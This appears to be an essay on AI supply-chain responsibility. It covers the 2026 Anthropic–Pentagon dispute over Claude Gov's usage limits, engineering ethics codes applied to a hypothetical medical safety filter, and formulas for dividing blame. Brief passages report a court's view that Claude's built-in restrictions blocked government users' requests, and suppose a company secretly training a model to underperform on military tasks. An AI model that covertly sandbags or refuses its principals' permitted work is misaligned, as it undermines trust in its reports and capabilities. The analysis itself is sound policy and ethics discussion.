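A dispute in the United States has tested what happens when a powerful customer rejects a builder's limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

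These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not see their prompts, change the model or shut it down. The limits caused no trouble for some time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, and that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

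The Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the forbidden things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). So the two sides mainly disagreed about who should make the final decision.

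On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

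On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal notice followed on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

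Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that call for different kinds of review. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. By then the government had backed away from its original warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

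Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another company, and she did not hold that it must accept a supplier's limits. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. In March, she had already said that she was ruling on the government's response rather than on the policy debate (Fortune, 2026).

The other case, under a 2018 supply chain security law, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, and on 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to consider Claude a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government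 users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation overseas. The majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's political views, and that balancing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary of War.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

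The rulings differ partly because the laws do, but they also describe Anthropic's control differently. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems. The majority in Washington stressed that a model can carry its maker's restrictions. Both are partly true, since a company that can't see or switch off a model may still have trained it to refuse certain requests. A customer has good reason to ask about such refusals before relying on a model in combat. But refusals the maker discloses are very different from sabotage, and the dissent is more persuasive on that point.

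The September ruling left the designation under the 2018 law in force, and Judge Lin's ruling against the other measures also stood. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because since 2018 the full court had reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

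### Who should set the limits

The case for the government starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a military budget, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. The limits a company sets also depend on who owns it. Someone who welcomes Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance may be less happy when another owner adjusts a chatbot to suit his own politics, as Musk did with Grok.

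There is also a practical military objection to such limits. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Still, having to phone a supplier for even an occasional exception would work poorly in a war.

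Builders can justify setting limits partly by what they know about their models. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon on its own operations. This is a strong reason for the limit on autonomous weapons. A developer that knows its model makes certain mistakes should disclose them, just as the developer in the hospital case should have warned about urgent symptoms. It may also decline to supply the model for a use in which those mistakes would kill people. But the Pentagon tests each new model, and with enough evidence it might reasonably reach a different conclusion about reliability.

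Technical knowledge counts for less for surveillance. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main objection was that the law had not kept up with what AI can do. That is a political judgement, on which an AI company has no special authority. Like any other company, it is free to decline work it considers wrong, and it may become complicit if it knows what a customer plans and goes ahead. Even an elected government can be a bad principal, and "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard if the government that wants to use the system interprets the law for itself, at least until a court intervenes.

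A company that refuses to sell to the military does not thereby gain a veto over it. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As long as that is true, Anthropic's limits keep it out of certain activities without preventing the government from pursuing them. But this means a limit is easiest to justify when it has the least effect on what the government can do. If every capable supplier imposed the same rule, or only one supplier existed, a private decision would in effect become national policy, and the democratic objection would be much stronger.

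In that situation Congress would be a better authority than the company or the Pentagon, because it could debate the limits openly and apply them to every supplier. Until Congress sets them, it seems reasonable to let a builder limit its own product and to let the customer buy elsewhere. The builder should state its limits before the customer depends on the product. A company that trained a model to perform badly on military tasks without telling the Pentagon would come close to the sabotage that the supply chain laws are meant to prevent.

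This freedom to refuse is of little use to the volunteer, because the Pentagon could download the filter without signing anything. A volunteer who objected could only speak out or stop working on future versions.

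## What engineering codes ask of tool builders

The volunteer never signed anything with the hospital, but professional codes of ethics describe duties that don't depend on a contract. Three societies publish the codes most relevant to someone who writes safety software. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students and anyone who uses computing "in an impactful way". IEEE, the main society for electrical and electronics engineers, has a code of about a page, last revised in June 2020 according to Idaho State University. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) writes for engineers of every kind and last revised its code in July 2019.

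ACM requires a commitment to ethical conduct only from its members, and IEEE's *Ethical Guidelines & Policies* explains that everyone who joins IEEE agrees to follow its code. A volunteer who belongs to none of the three societies has made no such promise. The codes still help in judging the volunteer, because blame depends partly on whether someone fell below a generally expected standard of care, and a code is good evidence of what a profession expects.

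### The three codes applied to the filter

| Subject | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The public good is the primary consideration | Public safety, health and welfare are paramount | Public safety, health and welfare are paramount |
| Known limits | Disclose limitations and potential problems to the appropriate parties | Make honest and realistic claims | Omit no material fact |
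| Evaluation | Evaluate systems and their risks thoroughly, with "extraordinary care" for machine learning | Seek criticism and correct errors | Approve only documents that meet the applicable standards |
| Competence | Tell the employer or client about missing expertise | Be qualified, or fully disclose the relevant limitations | Take only work for which education or experience qualifies you |
| Danger | Report risks; whistle-blowing may be necessary if leaders don't act | Promptly disclose dangers to the public | If overruled when life or property is at risk, notify the employer or client and any appropriate authority |
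| Misuse by others | Protect against it, and consider not building the system if misuse is predictable | No clause | No general clause, but no business with firms you believe are dishonest |
| Systems that become infrastructure | Monitor adoption and accept more responsibility as it grows | No clause | No clause |

The volunteer wrote the filter to protect people, and ACM encourages unpaid work for the public good. But ACM also warns that well-intended actions can cause harm, and it obliges those responsible to undo or reduce that harm as far as possible. The clause doesn't specify who counts as responsible, and the volunteer's contribution to the injury is uncertain.

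The codes are clearest about disclosure. The volunteer knew that nobody had tested the filter on Portuguese and published it without saying so. For a free download, the "appropriate parties" in the ACM clause must include everyone who downloads it, so the warning belongs on the download page. NSPE also asks engineers to date their reports. A note that the filter passed its English tests in a particular month would help a hospital still running an old version.

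Disclosure matters even more because people tend to trust safety tools too much. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems*, an older article in ACM's magazine, lists exaggerated claims and excessive trust among seven "deadly sins" of safety-critical software. It warns that vendors may overstate the value of their tools and that a proof should never replace testing.

It is harder to decide how much the volunteer should have tested. ACM makes no exception for unpaid work, but nobody can test a filter in every language. A sensible reading is that the volunteer should have tested it in the languages people were likely to use and listed the rest as untested. The chairs of ACM's ethics committee describe a reading app that can enlarge text for people with poor eyesight but explains how in tiny print. They call it an ethical failure even though it meets its technical requirement. The volunteer's proved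 emergency-notice program failed in much the same way. ACM also warns that failing to design for inclusiveness may be unfair discrimination.

The competence clauses raise another problem, because the volunteer may know a lot about software but little about heart attacks. ACM tells professionals to disclose missing expertise to their employer or client, but the volunteer has neither. The IEEE clause covers technological tasks done "for others" and is easier to apply. It allows an unqualified person to do the work after disclosing the limitations, so the volunteer could state that no doctor had reviewed the list of urgent phrases.

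ACM also expects the leaders of a project to monitor how much society depends on it. ACM counts anyone with influence over a group as a leader, even without a title, so a volunteer who runs a popular project with a few helpers would probably qualify. If hospitals rely on the filter, its leaders should be good stewards of it and warn users long before they stop maintaining it. This seems right from a patient's point of view, but it means strangers can increase a volunteer's duties just by downloading the software. The volunteer can keep those duties manageable by stating early how much support users should expect.

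### Misuse and the neutral stance

None of the codes allows a tool builder to treat a tool's effects as entirely someone else's responsibility. But they leave plenty of room for general-purpose tools, and they differ considerably on how far a builder must consider misuse by others.

ACM asks the most. Its members should secure their systems against accidental and intentional misuse, and where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". The word "may" matters because misuse of almost any popular tool is predictable. A builder has to consider not implementing the system, but the clause gives no rule for weighing the harm against the benefits. Withholding the filter would leave small clinics without protection, so a warning about Portuguese seems better.

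One of ACM's fictional case studies resembles the volunteer's situation. Blocker Plus makes an internet filter that schools and libraries use to meet a US legal requirement to block material harmful to children. The company trains the filter on user feedback, and activists exploit this to block pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. ACM concludes that the company should have protected the filter better and must now correct it, even though outsiders caused the problem.

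The analysis of Blocker Plus is less helpful about filters that serve a censor. It accepts the product's purpose partly because federal law requires such filters, but a company that builds a political filter under an authoritarian government could also cite the law. ACM tells professionals to challenge unethical rules and allows them to break a rule if they have a compelling ethical reason and accept responsibility, which leaves much to the individual employee's judgement.

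Another case concerns neutrality. Rogue Services is a web host that promises to keep its customers online "no matter what", and most of them spread malware and spam. After Rogue refuses to intervene, security experts write a program to destroy the malicious services. ACM thinks the attack can be justified if it spares the honest customers, and it doesn't accept Rogue's promise as an excuse. But it admits that the duties of companies that host other people's content are unsettled. GitHub, for example, hosts code for keyloggers, which record what people type, and for tools that test security by breaking into systems.

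The IEEE and NSPE codes have no comparable clause on misuse, perhaps because they grew out of physical engineering, and a bridge can be misused in fewer ways than a program. Under the IEEE code, a builder who learned that people were using a tool dangerously would still have to act, because the duty to disclose dangers to the public applies regardless of who creates them.

The codes don't forbid military work. ACM requires that any intended harm be ethically justified. In one of its classroom exercises, Pat is writing guidance software for a bomb and thinks accuracy hardly matters because the explosion will be so large. Students have to find the people and constraints that Pat has overlooked. An engineer who verifies software for a military drone could therefore comply with the code, but would need a better justification than the claim that verification is neutral.

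### Uses nobody foresaw

ACM gives some guidance on releasing a tool to strangers in the case of Quinn, a researcher who built software to link anonymous medical and genetic records with social media posts. Quinn finds a bug and proposes publishing the code so that others can look for more. ACM advises against this because the tool could help someone identify patients. Quinn's motive is safety, but that alone does not justify publication. ACM suggests sharing the code only on request and under restrictions.

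The argument only partly applies to the filter. Linking records is dangerous when someone misuses it, whereas a filter that catches bad medical advice mostly does harm when people rely on it too much. The codes also don't specify how much foresight a builder owes to strangers. The volunteer should probably have expected people to use a medical filter in medicine, but could hardly have expected a hospital to install it on a machine that dispenses drugs.

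### Conflicts between an employer and the public

A paid engineer, unlike the volunteer, may have a manager who can overrule them. For example, a tester at the developer might find that the model underrates urgent symptoms, and a manager might decide to release it anyway.

NSPE gives the tester the most specific instruction. Its code says engineers should be faithful agents of their employers, but if an employer overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, they must notify the employer and "such other authority as may be appropriate". They must keep business information confidential, except where the law or the code authorises disclosure. ACM says only that whistle-blowing "may be necessary" if leaders don't act, and warns that careless reports can do harm. IEEE requires prompt disclosure but doesn't say to whom, and tells members not to retaliate against people who report violations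 of its code.

Even under the NSPE rule, the tester faces hard decisions. The model may give millions of people good advice and a few people fatal advice, so it is debatable whether releasing it "endangers life". It may also be unclear which authority deals with a chatbot. And the codes can't protect the tester's job. The lecturer in *Proof Automation*, who tells students that most of them are bound by the ACM code, lists direct confrontation among their options but adds, "Not always safe!" The lecturer also suggests consulting a mentor or helping to write the policies of a department or professional society.

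Volkswagen's "Dieselgate" scandal shows how much depends on whether engineers report a problem to the authorities. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that the company's engineers told managers, but not the authorities, that they objected to software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions inspections. The scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by 2017, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

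A code can still strengthen an engineer's position within a company. In *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code*, published in Scientific American, ACM's president wrote that her favourite response to the code came from a young programmer who now knew how to answer the boss if a similar request came up.

### Individual duties and collective decisions

The three codes mainly address individuals. NSPE explains that only "real persons" can perform professional services or set a company's policies, and it forbids engineers from using a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. This is a good answer to an engineer who blames the company, but it is less useful when harm results from many people's decisions that each look acceptable on their own.

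*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that some questions, such as whether a company should build a tool at all, belong to business ethics rather than to the developers. The most important decision in the hospital case was to run the chatbot without nurses to review its answers. Hospital administrators may have made that decision without an engineer present, and administrators have usually not agreed to follow the ACM, IEEE or NSPE codes.

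ACM tries to influence organisations through their leaders, whom it asks to adopt policies that fit its code, reward people who follow those policies and act when someone violates them. It also asks professionals to analyse how a system's parts behave in combination. But no leader has authority over a whole AI supply chain, and professionals can analyse only the combinations they know about.

### Enforcement

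ACM treats violations of its code as inconsistent with membership and invites members to report them. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, from 1992, but that "it didn't happen a lot". He said ACM now mainly wants to talk with people and companies about their decisions and help them repair any harm. An expelled member loses some standing but can still write software.

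NSPE is a voluntary society too, but many of its members hold a licence, and NSPE notes that professional engineers must also comply with the laws and conduct rules of the places where they practise. A state licensing board can take away an engineer's right to practise. Most people who write software, including safety software, need no licence, so no board can stop them from working by revoking one.

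Licensed engineering also has a useful way to record who did what. Under the NSPE code, engineers may sign and seal only plans that they prepared or directed, in subjects they understand. One engineer can take responsibility for coordinating an entire project, provided that qualified engineers have signed each technical part. For the hospital chatbot, one person would sign for the model, another for the filter and a third for how the two work together. If nobody had been willing to sign for the chatbot's use in Portuguese, the hospital would have known about the gap before the patient encountered it.

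This would suit a hospital that orders a custom system, but not one that downloads a filter from a stranger. The volunteer who wrote the filter didn't make it for a particular project, and might reasonably refuse to sign off on a service they had never seen. Requiring a licence to write safety tools would probably also drive away many of the people who now write them for free.

Professions don't always use their rules for the public's benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code prohibited engineers from competing on price until American courts struck down the rule under antitrust law, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1978.

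### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara and colleagues tested in 2018 whether the ACM code changes software developers' decisions. They first tried interviewing people about ethical decisions at work, but interviewees had trouble remembering any or were uncomfortable discussing them. The researchers instead wrote short scenarios, drawing on online posts by programmers, an earlier study of business students and two news stories. They kept 11, covering topics such as code quality, user data and the duty to report a problem.

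The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. In each scenario, participants then chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

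The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. This was still true after excluding the few students who seemed not to have read the code properly. In the scenario based on Volkswagen, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. In the scenario about the duty to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, and a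 code might matter more in a real dispute, when an employee needs something to show a manager.

News stories may influence developers more than principles do. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate were willing to write the cheating software, while some of the others were. But the researchers did not randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

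*Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) still described the effectiveness of such codes as underexplored, and set up a randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals, using a multimedia version of the ACM code. This format addresses a weakness of the 2018 experiment, since few people read a company's ethics page closely.

Experiments can also examine what engineers build instead of what they say. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's math performance. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then assessed 8.2 million predictions. Biased training data mattered most. Portuguese test messages might therefore help the volunteer more than rereading the ACM code.

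Ethics teaching also has mixed results. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of two groups of more than 460 computing students and professionals. People who had completed an ethics course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and agency, but they also believed more strongly in technological solutions to social problems. The surveys can't show that the courses caused either difference. At work, engineers often lack instructions specific enough to follow. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, concludes that companies don't apply ethical guidelines enough in day-to-day development.

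### New texts for mathematicians, engineers and auditors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) rejects the idea that mathematicians can claim neutrality because a theorem is true whoever uses it. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people at Leiden University in September 2025, after which a smaller group spent eight months writing it. Under the declaration, mathematicians who use AI in published research remain fully responsible for the correctness of that research and may not give credit or responsibility to the machine. They should also evaluate the ethical consequences of their work to the best of their abilities, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

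The declaration warns that AI companies can use formal proofs as an almost unlimited source of feedback for training models, because a computer can check the proofs without human help. Some of the resulting general-purpose models may then be used for warfare or mass surveillance. Someone who adds a proof about prime numbers to a public library of formal proofs could therefore contribute, very indirectly, to a weapon.

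The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that mathematicians risk becoming complicit if they fail to act. Like Kutz's account of complicity, this warning is more convincing when applied to someone who joins a company knowing what its models are for than to the contributor to the library, who can't take the proof back. The warning also depends on whether skill at proving theorems carries over to other kinds of reasoning, which the declaration calls an assumption.

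Unlike the engineering codes, the declaration has separate recommendations for individuals, professional organisations and funders, governments, and AI companies. It asks governments to regulate the AI industry and asks companies to let employees speak openly about corporate policy. Mathematicians can sign it, but it does not set up a body to investigate those who ignore it.

Older professions are also revising their codes for AI. In April 2026, Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers added guidance on how its members should maintain integrity and accountability when they use AI tools (ICE, 2026). The guidance covers engineers who rely on these tools, while the duties of the people who build them fall under other codes.

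The United Kingdom has also planned a code for AI assurance providers, firms that test or audit AI systems for other organisations. Such firms need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because their customers often want a favourable result. The rating agencies had the same problem before the 2007 financial crisis. NSPE's rules already require engineers to disclose conflicts of interest, reveal who is paying for their public statements, and refuse fees that depend on an outcome if this could compromise their judgement. An auditor paid only when a model passes would plainly violate the last rule.

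Other rules would need changing. NSPE forbids engineers in private practice to review a colleague's current work for the same client without the colleague's knowledge. The rule is courteous, but it would prevent surprise tests. Confidentiality is a harder problem. An auditor who discovers that a model underrates urgent symptoms owes discretion to the developer who paid for the audit, but the hospitals that use the model most need the warning. The writers of the assurance code will have to decide when the auditor may warn the hospitals.

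## Calculating each party's share of responsibility

Professional codes set duties for tool builders but don't explain how to calculate how much of an injury to attribute to a builder who neglected one. Computer scientists have proposed formulas for this. Most start from causation and measure what each party could have done, alone or with others, to prevent the outcome. Blame also depends on knowledge and wrongdoing. Several formulas account for knowledge, but hardly any account for wrongdoing.

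### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election with eleven voters. If the result was 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed it by voting the other way. If it was 11–0, no single voter could have, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), deal with both cases by defining a party's degree of responsibility as

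1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the party's own act would alter the outcome. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each of the winner's supporters has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

To apply this to the hospital case, we have to fix who could have done what. Assume that the developer could have repaired the model, that the volunteer could have published the fact that nobody had tested the filter on Portuguese, and that the hospital could have checked the filter's documentation and acted on it. The repair alone would have saved the patient. So would a published limit together with a hospital that acted on it, but neither of these would have worked without the other. (This leaves out the nurses who could have reviewed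 the answers. They return below.)

The developer's degree of responsibility is 1, because its repair needed nobody else's help. For the volunteer, the hospital would first have to start reading documentation. That is one other change, so k is 1 and the volunteer's degree is 1/2. The hospital's degree is also 1/2, because it needed the volunteer to publish something worth reading.

Each number measures how close that party came to being able to prevent the injury by itself, so the numbers don't have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 2.

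### What the parties knew

Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge separately, in what they call the degree of blame. List the situations that the party considered possible before it acted, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add up the results:

degree of blame = sum of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

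Suppose the volunteer saw a 10 per cent chance that the filter would end up in a situation like the hospital's, and no danger otherwise. The volunteer's degree of blame is then 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. If a reasonable person would have put the chance at 40 per cent, the degree of blame is 0.2 instead.

The formula doesn't specify which of these probabilities to use. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is calculated from the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure, and the degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what the doctor would then have believed. Philosophers who disagree about whether blame requires actual awareness would therefore also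 disagree about which probabilities to put into the formula.

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) judge each party by what it ought to have known. They consider systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a human. If the model gets a case wrong without flagging it, they hold the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible, along with the AI itself, even if the human would have made the same mistake. This rule is severe for people who build filters and monitors. It makes sense as a duty to flag doubtful cases, but much less as a way to assign shares of the harm, because flagging the case would not have prevented the harm if the human would have made the same mistake.

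### Blame for a group

Measures of responsibility that vary one party's conduct at a time can miss what a group could have done. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. In this example of the problem of many hands, each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would make almost no difference. An individual measure therefore assigns him almost no blame, although the fishermen together destroyed the fishery.

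Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess groups first. A group's blameworthiness depends on how far it could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and on what that would have cost:

group blameworthiness = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) / N.

The cost includes time, effort, risk and the trouble of organising. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less they matter. If a group had several options, the one with the highest result counts. Fishermen who could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing are very blameworthy, while fishermen who share no language and can't organise are not. In AI supply chains, where the parties may never have heard of each other, the cost of coordinating would often be high too.

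To divide the group's blameworthiness, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the parties joining the group one at a time, and note how much the group's blameworthiness rises as each one joins. A party's share is its average contribution over all possible orders of joining. If n is the number of parties, S is any group that includes party j, s is the size of that group and b is group blameworthiness, then

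share of j = sum over all S of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [b(S) − b(S without j)].

The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which j joins just after the other members of S and before everyone else. Friedenberg and Halpern defend this method with three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blameworthiness, renaming the parties must not change their shares, and a party that adds more to every group's blameworthiness in one scenario than in another must not get a smaller share in the first. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

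In the simple hospital case, ignoring cost, a group has blameworthiness 1 if it could have prevented the injury and 0 if it couldn't. The developer makes the difference in four of the six possible joining orders, all except the two in which it joins last, so its share is 2/3. The volunteer makes the difference only in the order where the hospital joins first and the developer last, so the volunteer's share is 1/6. The hospital's share is also 1/6.

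### The hospital case with probabilities

No real precaution is certain to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patient had a 10 per cent risk of injury without any of the three acts. If only the developer had acted, by repairing the model, the risk would have fallen by 6 percentage points. If only the volunteer and the hospital had acted, the volunteer by publishing the limit and the hospital by following it, the risk would have fallen by 5. All three acts together would have cut it by 9 points rather than 11, because both precautions would have caught some of the same dangerous answers. Neither the volunteer's act nor the hospital's would have reduced the risk without the other, whether or not the developer repaired the model.

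| Order of joining | Developer adds | Volunteer adds | Hospital adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, volunteer, hospital | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Developer, hospital, volunteer | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Volunteer, developer, hospital | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Hospital, developer, volunteer | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Volunteer, hospital, developer | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Hospital, volunteer, developer | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 5.33 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

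The averages add up to 9 points, which meets the first requirement. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition leaves them as degrees of 0.0533, 0.0183 and 0.0183. Dividing each by the total gives shares of about 59, 20 and 20 per cent. The volunteer and the hospital each get slightly more than their previous 1/6 because they could have caught some cases that the repair would have missed.

Cost can change the shares considerably. Suppose repairing the model would have cost half of N, while the warning and the check would have cost almost nothing. The developer's 6 points then count as 3. All three acts together count as 4.5, which is less than the 5 points for the warning and the check alone, so the group's blameworthiness falls to 5 points. The shares become 40 per cent for the developer and 30 per cent each for the others. Choosing N is a moral decision, because it sets how much money a developer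 may save at a given risk to patients.

Friedenberg and Halpern work through the example of a seven-member committee that fails to pass a bill, although everyone agrees it should pass. A member's blameworthiness is about 0.073 if switching her vote would have had a cost of 2,000, and 0.120 if the cost would have been 500. Even a member who voted for the bill has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. By the same reasoning, a volunteer who published the warning might still bear a small share of responsibility if they could easily have pressed hospitals to read it.

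### How the shares move

These figures depend on which parties are listed and what each could have done. The next table returns to the version in which every precaution is certain to work and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Developer | Volunteer | Hospital | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | – |
| The hospital would have acted on any warning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – |
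| Nurses' review was possible and would have been enough | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | – |
| A colleague of the volunteer could also have published the limit | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Two hospital departments both had to act | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 in total | – |

The volunteer's share ranges from zero to one half, although the volunteer did the same thing in every case. If the hospital would have obeyed any warning, its response is no longer a choice, and the formula gives it a share of zero. That can't be right, because the hospital opened the service without trying it in Portuguese. The formula leaves out something the hospital should have done, and adding the nurses to the calculation restores it.

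With the nurses available, the hospital could have prevented the injury alone, so the volunteer adds nothing to any group and their share of responsibility drops to 0. Chockler and Halpern's measure still gives the volunteer a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the warning would have mattered if the hospital had chosen to rely on the documentation instead of nurses.

If a colleague could have published the same limit, the volunteer's share halves and the hospital's rises. People seem to reason in a related way. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) found that judgments of a person's responsibility depend partly on how easily somebody else could have replaced them. This gives some psychological support to the excuse that "someone else would have done it", but it doesn't answer Thompson's objection.

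Splitting the hospital into two departments is the most worrying change, because the split may exist only on the organisation chart. The hospital's total stays at 1/6, but the volunteer's share halves and the developer's rises. A company with an interest in the result could therefore dispute how the parties are counted.

How people divide fault also depends on which parties they can assign it to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping and a harmful weight-loss plan. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it.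 The system's share often went to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Depending on the counting method, this happened in an estimated 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which jurors had blamed the system.

### Games and chance

The results of the formulas above also depend on which events the model includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each has degree of responsibility 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Suzy can have degree 1, while Billy has 0. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to assigning Billy no responsibility. If two assassins shoot the same person without knowing about each other, most people would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

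One proposed alternative is to model events as a game in which the players move in turn and may not know what others have done. Analysts can then ask who had the power to prevent the outcome before play began, who could knowingly have prevented it as events unfolded, and whose conduct made the difference given what the others were doing. For each question, they can use the Shapley value to convert the answer into shares of responsibility.

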